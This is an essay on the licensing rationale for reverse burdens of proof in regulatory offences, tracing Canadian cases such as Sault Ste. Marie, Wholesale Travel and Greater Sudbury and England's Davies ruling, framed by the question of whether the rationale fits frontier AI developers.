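# The licensing rationale for reversing the burden of proof, and whether it fits frontier AI developers

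## Who has to prove what, and the argument from choosing to enter

A reverse onus makes the defendant, not the prosecution, prove a point on which guilt depends. Safety and environmental laws in several countries contain such rules. Typically, once the prosecution proves that a company caused pollution or exposed people to danger, the company is convicted unless it proves that it took enough care. Section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, for instance, makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

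The licensing rationale, one defence of these rules, holds that whoever chooses to enter a hazardous, regulated activity accepts its burdens, including this burden of proof. The name comes from comparing that person to a licence holder who agrees to conditions, though the argument can apply where no licence exists. Judges and scholars developed it for employers, drivers and traders. Whether it also fits frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, depends on what it requires of a defendant. Understanding that requires a few rules about proof.

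### Legal and evidential burdens

In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. English lawyers usually cite *Woolmington v DPP* (1935) for this rule. In that case the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that defendants need not prove their innocence and only have to raise a doubt about their guilt. The presumption of innocence is the defendant's right to be acquitted if a reasonable doubt remains.

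Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different things. The legal burden is the duty to prove a point, and the party who bears it loses if the point stays unproved. The evidential burden is much lighter. The party who bears it has to point to enough evidence to raise an issue, which the other side must then disprove. The law lecturer Richard Glover notes in *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (2006) that a party with only an evidential burden does not have to prove anything. Many writers therefore find it confusing to call this a burden of proof.

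The standard of proof depends on who carries the legal burden. Under the model jury directions for England and Wales in the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the prosecution must make the jury "sure", while a defendant with the legal burden need only show that something is more likely than not. Courts attach no official percentage to "sure", but *Time to abandon "beyond reasonable doubt"* (Keane and McKeown, 2018) gives the common estimate of at least 90%.

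Suppose a machine injures a worker, and the prosecution proves everything else, leaving only the question of whether the firm could reasonably have taken more care. After hearing the evidence, the jury thinks it 60% likely that the firm could have.

If the prosecution bears the legal burden, the jury must acquit, because a 60% chance that the firm could reasonably have done more falls well short of "sure". If the firm bears only an evidential burden, it might raise the issue by pointing to its inspection log and an engineer's testimony. The prosecution must then make the jury sure that the firm could reasonably have done more, and 60% is again too low. (Had the firm pointed to no evidence, the jury would not have considered the issue and would have convicted on the rest of the case.) If the firm bears the legal burden, it must show that it probably did all it reasonably could. The jury puts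 the chance of that at 40%, so the firm is guilty.

If the jury instead thinks there is only a 40% chance that the firm could have done more, then there is a 60% chance that it could not have, which is enough for the firm to discharge even the legal burden.

| Who bears the burden on the point about care | 60% likely that the firm could have done more | 40% likely that the firm could have done more |
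|---|---|---|
| Prosecution bears the legal burden | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Firm bears only an evidential burden, and meets it | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Firm bears the legal burden | Guilty | Not guilty |

So a reverse legal burden changes the verdict only when the jury's estimate lies between 50% and roughly 90%. (At exactly 50% the firm loses, because it has not shown that its account is the likelier one.) Real jurors may set the upper limit elsewhere. For *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof*, McKeown, Keane and Stares (2025) surveyed 1,152 people eligible for jury service. According to New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (2026), 76% of respondents believed they had to be "absolutely certain" to convict, and 10% thought "probable" was enough. For the 76%, the range runs from 50% to almost 100%, while for the 10% it almost disappears.

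Suppose a hundred firms are on trial, and each jury correctly estimates a 60% chance that the firm before it could reasonably have done more. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the juries acquit all hundred, including about sixty that could reasonably have done more. Under a reverse legal burden, they convict all hundred, including about forty that did everything they reasonably could. Anyone who defends a reverse burden has to explain why convicting those forty is justified.

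One possible explanation is that they were guilty anyway, because the legislature defined the offence as causing the danger and added care only as an excuse. Brian Dickson, Chief Justice of Canada, rejected this reasoning in *Whyte* (1988). In the passage that Glover quotes, Dickson said that such a rule violates the presumption of innocence because it "permits a conviction in spite of a ...". On this view, it should not matter whether the drafter put the disputed point in the offence or in the defence. The legal scholar Glanville Williams borrowed an example to show that the wording can make little difference: "all animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs". Glover sides with Campbell, a critic of Williams, who thought the difference was real because an offence names conduct that there is reason to avoid, and a defence names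 what exonerates someone who did it anyway. Campbell's distinction works well for drunkenness at the wheel, which was Glover's subject, but less well for running a factory, which is lawful and useful and always carries some risk. People would blame the firm mostly for its lack of care.

### Regulatory offences and *Sault Ste. Marie*

Reverse onuses about care mostly belong to regulatory offences, which set standards for a lawful activity. Selling impure food, breaking traffic rules and polluting rivers are typical examples, as opposed to murder or theft, which people think wrong in themselves. British judges created the category in the mid-nineteenth century so that prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind in petty cases. It did not stay small. Canada's Department of Justice estimated in 1983 that there were about 97,000 federal regulatory offences alone, a figure that the Ontario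 judge Rick Libman cites in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*

Canada's modern scheme comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of all its garbage. The company buried a group of freshwater springs under fill, piled the garbage on top, and let the mound slope to within twenty feet of a creek. Pollution resulted, and a court convicted the company. Prosecutors also charged the city under a statute that covered anyone who discharged polluting material or caused or permitted its discharge. The penalty was a fine of up to $5,000, and a repeat offender risked a year in prison.

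The lower courts disagreed about whether the prosecution had to prove anything about the city's state of mind. Dickson, then an ordinary member of the Court, thought that judges had limited themselves by recognising only two options. Under the first, the prosecution had to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which was virtually impossible in most regulatory cases. Under the second, it had to prove only the act. Supporters of the second, harsher option argued that people take more care when they know that no excuse will help them, and that proving fault in thousands of petty cases would clog the courts. Dickson replied that nobody had shown that people did take more care, and asked why a person already taking every reasonable precaution would take more. He added that courts already hear evidence of diligence at sentencing, so they might as well hear it when deciding guilt.

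The Court therefore recognised three classes of offence:

- Offences of full *mens rea* (a guilty mind). The prosecution must prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. True crimes belong here.
- Offences of strict liability. The prosecution proves the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant escapes by proving due diligence, which means having taken all reasonable care, on the balance of probabilities. Regulatory offences belong here unless the statute indicates otherwise.
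- Offences of absolute liability. The act alone is enough and care is no defence. The legislature must have made this clear.

For a company, due diligence means that the people who direct it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work. Sault Ste. Marie had offered no evidence for this defence because no court had told it that the defence existed. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial.

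Dickson gave two reasons for making the defendant prove diligence instead of making the prosecution prove negligence. First, the defendant is generally the only one with "the means of proof", particularly when it is a large and complex corporation. Second, the arrangement is not unfair, because the alternative is absolute liability, which allows no defence.

Neither reason is enough to justify a legal burden. Dickson wrote that one may expect the accused "to come forward with the evidence of due diligence", and an evidential burden would require exactly that. Absolute liability was also not the only alternative. The criminal law scholar Don Stuart, whose criticism Libman reports, pointed out that the Court could have left the prosecution to prove negligence, and that its "halfway house" was the least favourable of the intermediate options for the accused. The Law Reform Commission of Canada,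 on whose work Dickson relied, had recommended the same burden on defendants but without the threat of jail, which the judgment kept.

### The licensing rationale in five steps

Choice plays no part in those two reasons. It does appear elsewhere in the judgment, where Dickson dealt with the fact that the city had no obligation to collect garbage in the first place: the statute said only that it "may". That made no difference, Dickson held, since the law is full of cases in which a person has no duty to act but takes on duties by acting. The licensing rationale starts from this thought and carries it further. Set out in full, it has five steps:

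1. The defendant chose to enter the activity.
2. It knew, or should have known, that the activity was hazardous and regulated.
3. It gains from the activity and controls it.
4. It therefore accepts the duties attached to the activity.
5. Those duties include proving that it took care.

Lord Diplock stated much of this in the House of Lords case *Sweet v Parsley* (1970). He said that where an activity endangers the public and citizens "have a choice whether they participate or not", a court may infer that Parliament meant to put a higher duty of care on those who do. That covers steps 1 and 4, and part of step 2. The hazard in step 2 matters as much as the regulation. Glover accepts that the licensing argument does not cover watching television without a licence, which British law made an offence. The viewer may know that the law requires a licence, but a television poses no obvious risk to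 anyone.

Step 3 combines gain and control. For gain, Glover cites *Hobbs v Winchester Corporation* (1910), a case about unsound meat, in which Lord Justice Farwell said that the butcher, not the public, should take the risk. *Sault Ste. Marie* illustrates control with two examples. A householder who pays a business to take away the garbage is probably not responsible if the collector tips it into a river. A large corporation that hands its industrial waste to a small local contractor with no experience of such work is probably in an entirely different position, because it, unlike the householder, could realistically have controlled how the contractor did the job.

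Glover makes the fullest case for step 5, arguing that someone who voluntarily engages in a lawful but seriously dangerous activity "can be taken to have accepted a reverse legal burden" as a condition of entry. In Glover's view, courts should normally presume that such a burden is justified, although a defendant may rebut the presumption. Glover builds on Justice Peter Cory's reasons in the Canadian case *Wholesale Travel* (1991) and on *Davies* (2002), in which the English Court of Appeal upheld section 40 partly because the defendant had chosen the work.

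Unlike two other arguments for reversing the burden of proof, the licensing rationale depends on the defendant having chosen to enter the activity. The argument that the defendant knows the facts best would apply just as well to someone who never chose the activity. The argument that the alternative is liability with no defence at all rests on what the legislature could have enacted.

Step 5, the step from duty to proof, is the most disputed because it does not follow from the other four. Steps 1 to 4 concern how a firm must behave, while step 5 concerns who loses when a court cannot tell how the firm behaved. A legislature can settle the two separately, and Ontario's courts had in effect done so before 1978. In *Industrial Tankers* (1968), a judge applied the same pollution section under which Sault Ste. Marie was later tried, and required the prosecution to prove a lack of reasonable care.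 Other Ontario judges read the section as placing the burden on the accused, but polluters had to take the same precautions on either reading.

The forty careful firms did everything they accepted at step 4. The licensing rationale justifies their convictions only if they also accepted being convicted whenever they could not prove their care. Hardly any firm says this on entering a trade, so "can be taken to have accepted" describes a judge's inference about what entry ought to imply. Nor can entry make every condition fair. A statute might declare that anyone who opens a chemical plant gives up the right to a lawyer, but nobody would think that opening the plant made this fair. The rationale therefore needs a further reason why the burden of proving care is an acceptable condition of entry.

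Perhaps the best candidate is that care in a dangerous trade includes running a proper system, and a proper system leaves records. A firm that cannot show even on the balance of probabilities that it was careful has probably neglected part of its duty. This argument has some force, but it relies on the defendant's access to the evidence, so it partly depends on the argument about knowledge. A legislature that wants records can also make it an offence not to keep them.

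Canadian judges split over the reversed burden after the Charter of Rights and Freedoms made the presumption of innocence a constitutional right. In *Ellis-Don*, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that the burden approved in *Sault Ste. Marie* violated that right, as Kehoe recounts in *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences*. The Supreme Court then upheld the burden in *Wholesale Travel* by five votes to four. According to Libman, the dissenters pointed to an evidential burden as the less intrusive alternative.

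## Wholesale Travel: the argument in Canada's Supreme Court

The case that divided the judges arose from the Wholesale Travel Group's advertisements for vacation packages at "wholesale prices". Prosecutors alleged that customers paid more for the packages than the company did, and charged it with five counts of false or misleading advertising under the federal Competition Act. According to Libman, the maximum penalty depended on the procedure prosecutors chose. Under the simpler procedure, it was a $25,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Under the procedure for serious cases, it was five years in prison, a fine set at the court's discretion, or both.

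Prosecutors did not have to prove that the company knew the advertisements were false, or that it had been careless. The Act gave a defendant a defence "if he establishes that" the falsehood resulted from an error and that he had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent it. He also had to prove that he had promptly taken reasonable steps to tell the public about the error. The Supreme Court struck out this last requirement because someone who had not been negligent could be convicted for failing to meet it. The harder question was whether Parliament could make the defendant prove the error and the due diligence.

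The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the burden of proof in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991) before any court had heard evidence on whether Wholesale Travel had been careful, careless or dishonest in its advertisements. According to the headnote (the summary printed above the judgment), the trial judge ruled the provisions unconstitutional and dismissed the charges before hearing any evidence. The Ontario High Court sent the case back for trial. The Ontario Court of Appeal then deleted the words "if he establishes that" and ordered a new trial, and both sides appealed.

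### Cory's licensing argument

Justice Cory began by distinguishing crimes from regulatory offences. In his view, a conviction for false advertising meant only that the defendant had fallen below a required standard of care. He concluded that a Charter right could have a different scope in a regulatory case, and gave two justifications, one based on licensing and the other on the vulnerability of the public.

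In a passage that Glover quotes, Cory wrote that the essential question in an ordinary criminal trial is whether the accused chose to do what the charge alleges. The regulated defendant, by contrast, is "assumed to have made the choice to engage in the regulated activity". Under the licensing argument, Wholesale Travel made the relevant choice when it went into the business of selling holidays, and a court then only had to ask whether the company had met the responsibilities that came with that business.

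Cory drew here on the legal scholar Genevra Richardson, who in 1987 had questioned whether people convicted of regulatory offences without proof of fault were as innocent as they looked. She thought they looked innocent because lawyers tend to view the offence "only in the context of its immediate past". A butcher who unknowingly sells bad meat seems blameless if one looks only at the day of the sale, but he took on the risk of some day selling bad meat when he opened the shop. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks of the butcher as a bystander. It does not help a court decide whether he was careless, because careful and careless butchers both take on that risk when they open a shop.

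Kernaghan Webb, another scholar whom Cory cited, wrote in 1989 that someone who has met the "entrance requirements" of a regulated activity has a "legally imposed or assumed awareness" of its risks. A licensed driver, for example, has passed a test on the rules. But advertisers take no such test, and the Competition Act applied to all of them.

Webb also did not think that entry settled the burden of proof. Libman reports that Webb argued in the same article that making the accused prove diligence on the balance of probabilities "sets too high a standard" for the presumption of innocence, although the government might still justify it as a reasonable limit on that right. Cory went further and held that the burden did not infringe the presumption at all.

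The argument also relies on the defendant's position once it is in business. Cory wrote that people who choose a regulated activity have "placed themselves in a responsible relationship to the public generally" and are "in the best position to control the harm which may result". Both points are good reasons for a duty of care. A travel agency can check its advertisement before printing it, while a customer cannot look up what the agency paid for the hotel. But being able to prevent a harm is different from being able to prove, perhaps years later, that one tried to. A small contractor may have had every chance to prevent an accident but be unable to show what it did because its foreman has died and its records have burned.

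Finally, Cory held that anyone who chooses to enter a regulated field accepts "certain terms and conditions". The one he named was an undertaking to meet a minimum standard of care, which is step 4 of the rationale. On the burden of proof, he relied mainly on enforcement, reasoning that regulation could not work effectively if the prosecution had to disprove diligence beyond reasonable doubt. Marie Comiskey, who studied Cory's Charter judgments and whose work Libman cites, regards the need for effective prosecution as the driving force behind this part of his reasons. The choice to enter therefore explains why Cory thought regulated defendants could expect different treatment, but not why that treatment had to take the form of this burden.

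Cory limited the argument to conduct whose danger would alert a reasonable person that it is probably regulated. It does not apply to conduct "so mundane and apparently harmless" that nobody would think of regulation. He cited two American cases that illustrate the difference. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a person with a criminal record, because living in a city would not alert anyone to such a rule. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the same court allowed a prosecution for possessing unregistered hand grenades, which anyone would expect the law to control.

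Holiday advertising falls somewhere between the two. It injures nobody, but a company that publishes prices can expect some law against publishing false ones. Cory's test can cover such advertising because it refers to the risk that conduct "engenders for others" as well as to inherent danger. Glover's later version is confined to serious risks to public health and safety, so it would have trouble covering false advertising, the offence for which Cory developed the argument.

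### The argument from vulnerability

Cory's other justification was that modern societies depend on extensive regulation, which matters most to people who are least able to protect themselves, such as employees and consumers. This argument does not depend on the defendant having chosen to enter a regulated field. If the government ordered a company to run a chemical plant, the workers would need just as much protection, but the company could say that it had never agreed to any terms of entry.

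The vulnerability argument is also open to objection, because criminal law protects vulnerable people too. In a 2003 case about being drunk in charge of a car, the English judge Lord Justice Clarke considered Cory's reasons and made this objection. Glover replies that Cory was speaking of protection from the side effects of lawful activity, which few ordinary crimes involve. That distinguishes pollution from burglary, but it is hard to see why a victim's need for protection should make it fairer to convict a careful polluter than a careful householder. If anything, the lawfulness of the activity makes convicting the careful polluter less fair, because the public wants the activity to continue and wants careful people to be willing to do it.

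Later courts and writers often cite *Wholesale Travel* for the idea that defendants chose to enter a regulated field. But Cory relied on both arguments together, and on the practical needs of enforcement, so his judgment gives the licensing rationale alone less support than those citations suggest.

### How the nine judges divided

Only Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé joined Cory's reasons. The other seven judges held that the burden infringed the presumption of innocence, because a court could convict while doubting whether the accused had been careless. They split over whether the government could justify the infringement.

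| Judges | Did the burden infringe the presumption of innocence? | Could the government justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cory and L'Heureux-Dubé | No | Yes, had it been necessary to decide |
| Iacobucci, Gonthier and Stevenson | Yes | Yes |
| Lamer, Sopinka, La Forest and McLachlin | Yes | No |

The burden therefore survived by five votes to four, although the judges rejected Cory's view of the presumption by seven to two.

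Section 1 of the Charter allows a government to limit a right if it can justify the limit. Under the test from *R. v. Oakes* (1986), it must show that its aim is important enough, that the measure is rationally connected to the aim, that the measure impairs the right as little as possible, and that its effects are proportionate to the aim. Justice Frank Iacobucci, writing for three judges, went through each requirement. On the importance of the aim and the lack of a milder alternative, he relied on the difficulty of proving the offence, since the accused usually knows the relevant facts and the prosecution would lose cases against guilty defendants without the reversed burden.

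Iacobucci raised the element of choice when he considered whether reversing the burden was proportionate. People who take part in regulated activities, he wrote, "must be taken to have accepted the consequential responsibilities and their penal enforcement". Those responsibilities included answering for harm that resulted from their lack of due diligence. He added that regulated parties were in the best position to prove diligence because in most cases they held the information.

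Five judges thus gave some weight to the choice to enter. Cory used it to help show that the burden infringed nothing, while Iacobucci used it to help justify an infringement. Iacobucci's sentence about accepted responsibilities does not establish step 5, because it covers harm that results from a lack of diligence, and the forty careful firms in the earlier example caused no such harm. To justify convicting them, he needed his further point about who holds the information.

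According to Libman, the criminal lawyer Alan Gold thinks Iacobucci's group weakened its position by borrowing from Cory while rejecting his conclusion about the presumption. This objection seems too strong, because a defendant's choice can bear on whether a limit to a right is fair even if it is too weak a reason to say that the right does not apply.

### Lamer's lighter burden

Chief Justice Antonio Lamer, who wrote the main dissent, accepted that convicting careless advertisers was an important aim and that the burden served it. But he said the government had not shown why it must convict the diligent to "catch" the others. Parliament could instead have used what he called a mandatory presumption of negligence. Once the prosecution proved that an advertisement was false, the court would have to find negligence unless the defendant presented evidence of diligence. That evidence would not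 have to show that diligence was more likely than not.

This is an evidential burden. Wholesale Travel could have met it with a costing sheet and an employee's testimony that they had checked the prices. If a defendant stayed silent, prosecutors would not have to look for evidence of negligence.

Iacobucci replied that under Lamer's rule the prosecution would still have to prove facts that mostly only the accused knew, so the rule would not achieve Parliament's aim as effectively. He was right that fewer careless firms would be convicted. Of the hundred firms that each had a 60% chance of having been careless, Lamer's rule would acquit every one that produced some evidence of care, including most of the sixty careless ones. But if the aim is to convict everyone who is guilty, every lighter burden fails, and so does the ordinary standard of proof for theft. The choice of burden should depend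 on how many careless defendants would escape conviction, and whether convicting them is worth also convicting some careful ones.

The Court had almost no evidence on whether prosecutors needed the reverse onus to secure convictions. The commentator John Webster, whom Libman quotes, found no evidence of a real problem in securing convictions under an evidential burden, or even under the traditional burden on the prosecution. He called the problem that the reverse onus was meant to solve "hypothetical". In *Canadian Oxy Chemicals* (1999), the Supreme Court further strengthened the prosecution's position by holding that investigators may obtain search warrants to seize evidence about a suspect's diligence. Archibald, Jull and Roach, who wrote a leading Canadian book on corporate liability, therefore doubt that the Court's 1991 reasoning will last.

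Investigators with a warrant can obtain an inspection log, but they cannot make a manager explain why the inspections stopped in March. Webb predicted that if a reasonable doubt about diligence were enough for an acquittal, the government would in effect lose the ability to impose a negligence standard on regulated activities. The majority's view was also a prediction. Without figures, the result depended on who had the burden of persuasion, and under section 1 the government must justify the limit. Lamer's opinion applies that rule more faithfully than Iacobucci's does.

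### Prison, companies and the critics

Lamer suggested another remedy, keeping the burden but removing the prison sentence. "Jail is jail, whatever the reason for it," he wrote, and "sending the innocent to jail is too high a price". Justices Gérard La Forest and Beverley McLachlin also gave the risk of prison as a reason for dissenting. La Forest would have accepted requiring the accused to raise a reasonable doubt about diligence, but he thought that requiring them to prove it went too far when the penalty could be five years in prison.

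Although a company cannot be imprisoned, Wholesale Travel could raise the objection about prison because the provisions also applied to individuals. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a corporation charged under such provisions may benefit from a finding that they violate a human being's rights. The objection therefore helps a company only where the same law also threatens people with prison. Most of the dissenters' reasoning would not apply to a statute that imposed only fines, and only on companies.

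Most academic criticism has focused on imprisonment. Peter Hogg, a constitutional scholar, thought it "quite a stretch" to call an offence regulatory when it carried five years in prison. Don Stuart, the critic of *Sault Ste. Marie*, called the majority's reasons "highly disturbing" and summed up the ruling as constitutional but wrong. He agreed with Lamer about the lighter alternative and argued that courts should look at the punishment a defendant faces, since it helps a prisoner little to learn that the offence was not really criminal.

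In 1992, Clayton Ruby and Kenneth Jull proposed a procedure based on the same idea. The prosecution would announce at the start whether it wanted a prison sentence. If it did, it would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, helped where appropriate by an evidential burden on the defendant. If it did not, or if the defendant was a corporation, the defendant would have to prove diligence, as in *Sault Ste. Marie*.

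Libman proposes a stricter rule, under which prosecutors who seek prison would have to prove a guilty mind and not merely negligence. He points out that Ontario's courts already encourage part of the procedure. In *Jenkins* (2010), Justice Doherty of the Ontario Court of Appeal said that prosecutors who want to try an absent defendant should first tell the judge if they intend to ask for custody.

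Both proposals would leave companies with the legal burden, which is a large concession to the majority. Kent Roach had argued for leaving it with them in a review published before the ruling. He complained that Ontario's law reform commission had pictured the typical defendant as an individual "outmatched by the state" and paid little attention to corporate misconduct. He thought it should have asked whether companies ought to benefit from every reasonable doubt before a court fines them for pollution or safety violations. Jennifer Quaid, a corporate crime scholar, likewise noted that in this field the harm is great, the risk is obvious and the company can take precautions, though she described the case for easing the prosecution's task as largely one of efficiency.

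The licensing rationale also looks more plausible for fines than for prison. A company that enters a trade for profit can treat fines as a cost it accepted. An employee who goes to prison did not decide that the company would enter the trade, and may have taken the job because they could find no other.

### The offence that Parliament replaced

Parliament has since abolished the offence at issue in *Wholesale Travel*. Since 1999, prosecutors in criminal misleading advertising cases have had to prove that the accused knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The maximum sentence remained five years. Less serious cases go through a civil procedure, and most cases under the Competition Act now seem to be resolved that way.

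Libman argues that this weakens the majority's reasoning, since the regulator no longer needs the reverse onus it once defended as essential. He cites *Benlolo* (2006) as evidence that the stricter criminal offence is workable. In that case, the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld prison terms for people who had run a mail fraud selling entries in an internet business directory. But that scheme was deliberate, so the case doesn't show how easily prosecutors can prove carelessness. Parliament also moved the burden of showing reasonable care to the civil procedure, where a company that meets it avoids a financial penalty and nobody risks prison. The change supports Lamer's suggestion about removing prison more than his case for a lighter burden.

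Libman's other main example is a 2004 amendment to the Criminal Code. After the Westray mining disaster killed twenty-six miners, Parliament made it easier to convict organisations of negligence causing death or injury, with the burden of proof on the prosecution. Safety statutes still cover the same conduct with the burden reversed. Libman compares a contractor fined $50,000 under Ontario's safety statute after a trench collapse with a Quebec company fined $100,000 under the Criminal Code after a press crushed a worker. The similar outcomes make it reasonable to ask why the burdens should differ. However, both defendants pleaded guilty, so neither case tested what either side could prove.

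Since Libman wrote, the Supreme Court has come closer to Lamer's view of punishment. In 2025 it held that Saskatchewan could not punish prisoners for serious disciplinary offences on the civil standard of proof. Law360's *SCC extends Charter-guaranteed presumption of innocence to inmate discipline proceedings* reports that the chief justice considered proof beyond reasonable doubt an "obvious" alternative that complied with the Charter. The ruling decides nothing about regulatory offences, and the licensing argument could not apply to prisoners, who did not choose to enter a regulated field. But it suggests that today's judges might examine more closely than Iacobucci did whether a milder rule would work.

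### Ellis-Don and Fitzpatrick

The majority's ruling still stands, and the Court has extended it well beyond advertising. The construction company Ellis-Don had a direct interest in the case because its own case, under Ontario's safety statute, raised the same question. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Her Majesty the Queen v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc*, Ellis-Don applied to take part eleven days before the hearing and was granted fifteen minutes of oral argument. In *Ellis-Don* (1992), the Supreme Court relied on *Wholesale Travel* to reverse the Ontario Court of Appeal, which had decided in the company's favour. The licensing rationale fits construction much better than advertising, because the danger is obvious and builders expect safety rules.

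*Fitzpatrick* (1995) applied the idea of accepted terms to self-incrimination rather than the burden of proof. Prosecutors accused a fisher of keeping more fish than his quota allowed and wanted to use his daily logs and the catch reports he had made by radio as evidence. A case note, *R v. Brendon Fitzpatrik*, records that the trial judge acquitted him after he argued that using the logs would violate his right against self-incrimination. The British Columbia Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal, and the Supreme Court agreed.

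La Forest, writing for the Court, held that a person who takes out a fishing licence must be presumed to know and accept its conditions, which included keeping these records. This is consistent with his dissent in *Wholesale Travel* four years earlier. A fisher knows when he applies for the licence that he will have to report his catch, and he can comply with that requirement every day. But if he has to prove diligence at a trial, he may fail even though he has complied with every condition. *Fitzpatrick* shows that acceptance can justify a great deal when a condition is stated in advance, and that a regulator can secure much of the evidence it needs without reversing the legal burden.

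### Greater Sudbury: proving a lack of control

The Supreme Court of Canada's most recent major ruling in this area is *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023). The Ontario city had hired Interpaving, a contractor, to repair a downtown water main. In September 2015 an Interpaving employee reversed a road grader through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. Ontario's regulations required a fence between the work site and the street, and a signaller to guide the driver, but the site had neither. A court convicted Interpaving as the workers' employer. Prosecutors charged the city as an employer too, because the safety statute defines an employer as anyone who employs workers or contracts for their services.

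The city replied that it had handed control of the work to Interpaving. Justice Sheilah Martin, with three colleagues, held that the prosecution did not have to prove control, and that a lack of control could matter only when the city tried to prove due diligence. Four other judges disagreed in two separate opinions. Because the Court was tied, the appeal failed and the Ontario Court of Appeal's ruling against the city stood.

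One of Cory's reasons for holding regulated people responsible was that they had control. On Martin's approach, a defendant bears the burden before anyone has established that it controlled the work, and it must prove that it lacked control. The city also had little choice about doing the work, since a municipality can hardly leave a water main broken. It could choose whether to use its own staff or a contractor, but under Martin's reading it was an employer either way.

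Three of the dissenting judges imagined a homeowner who hires a builder to repair the attic and pays someone else to check the work against the design. They asked whether the homeowner would be liable as an employer if a subcontractor then fell from a defective ladder. The example recalls Cory's own limit, since most people know that building work is dangerous, but few would guess that they had entered a regulated field and taken on every safety duty of the site by employing someone to look at their attic.

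In *The newest word in regulatory offences (R. v. City of Greater Sudbury)*, Jull (2024), who had criticised *Wholesale Travel* with Ruby, accepts this part of Martin's ruling. He argues that whoever hires a subcontractor has the best access to the contract and the arrangements under it, so it makes sense for that party to produce them. This argument rests on access to evidence, not on the choice to enter. He objects to Martin's statement that "stigma will not attach" to employers who break this duty, and argues that courts should worry less about stigma and more about the risk of wrongful convictions. He also notes that a defendant who proves diligence generally cannot recover the cost of doing so.

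Jull also distinguishes a real licensing scheme from most Canadian safety law. Under a licensing scheme, a builder would apply for a permit for a particular site and could lose it for breaking the conditions, much as a restaurant can lose its liquor licence. Canadian safety law mostly relies on prosecutors bringing charges after someone is hurt. The builder never receives a document that lists the terms, and no official checks beforehand that the builder can meet them. To say that the builder accepted conditions is therefore more of a metaphor than it was for Fitzpatrick, who held an actual licence.

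Sudbury did discharge the burden. In 2024 an Ontario judge upheld the trial judge's finding of due diligence. The city had warned Interpaving about chaotic traffic, passed on complaints from the public, raised concerns about fencing and attended progress meetings. The law firm Littler reports that prosecutors pointed to the city's "sweeping powers" over the site, and that the judge answered that the city had never exercised them. According to another law firm, Hicks Morley, the Court of Appeal refused on 31 March 2025 to hear a further challenge. That was nine and a half years after the accident, and Sudbury had inspectors, minutes and a legal department to help it show that it took reasonable care.

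## Davies: a plant hire firm and the duty holder who chose the work

The argument from choice reached English safety law in December 2002, in the case of David Janway Davies, who ran a plant hire firm. According to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, a note by the law firm CMS, Davies had just told a subcontractor that there was no more work for him and that he could go home. Davies then shouted to another worker to bring a JCB digger down to the workshop and park it close to the truck Davies was working on. The driver reversed with a restricted view behind him and crushed the subcontractor between the two vehicles.

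Prosecutors charged Davies under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, which requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to run their businesses without exposing non-employees to health or safety risks. Davies said that he had done everything reasonably practicable, and that his shouted instructions and the JCB's flashing lights should have alerted the subcontractor. The judge told the jury that Davies had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay £22,544.32 towards prosecution costs. He appealed on the burden of proof.

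### How section 40 works

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to duties to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to a few similar duties. The prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant owed the duty and that someone faced a risk. It does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. The accused then bears the burden of proof on practicability.

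The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, explains the standard in *Proving the offence*, its guidance for prosecutors. A duty holder, the person or company with the legal duty, may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. In a yard like Davies's, someone could have guided the driver, or the firm could have kept people on foot away from moving vehicles. Davies had to persuade the jury that neither of these precautions, nor any other, was reasonably practicable.

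Judges had disagreed about whether this was lawful, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence. In May 2002 Judge Robertshaw ruled in the Crown Court, in a case against Klockner Moeller, that section 40 imposed only an evidential burden. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* reports that the prosecution had listed the steps it thought the company should have taken. Robertshaw saw no injustice in making prosecutors prove what they were "prepared and able to allege with such particularity".

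### The Court of Appeal's five reasons

Seven months later, in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, the Court of Appeal took the opposite view. Lord Justice Tuckey accepted that section 40 made "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", since the jury could have convicted Davies without being sure that he could have done more. The state therefore had to justify it. Tuckey found it justified for reasons that CMS groups into five:

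1. The Act is regulatory, and its purpose is to protect people's health and safety.
2. The prosecution must first prove the duty and the failure to meet the safety standard, and the defendant may then answer in any way that shows it did what was reasonably practicable.
3. Duty holders have chosen to engage in the work and are in charge of it.
4. The defendant knows the relevant facts and, in complex cases, may be the only one with the expertise to judge them.
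5. The defendant does not face prison.

Tuckey also feared that an evidential burden would focus trials on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done rather than on what the defendant did. When the Court of Appeal summarised his judgment in 2021, it counted this as a separate reason and treated the duty holder's choice to do the work as part of the first reason.

Tuckey made the argument from choice in paragraph 25, which Glover quotes. He described duty holders as "persons who have chosen to engage in work or commercial activity (probably for gain)". They were in charge of that activity, and by operating in a regulated field they "must be taken to have accepted the regulatory controls that go with it". The passage covers the first four steps of the licensing rationale almost in order.

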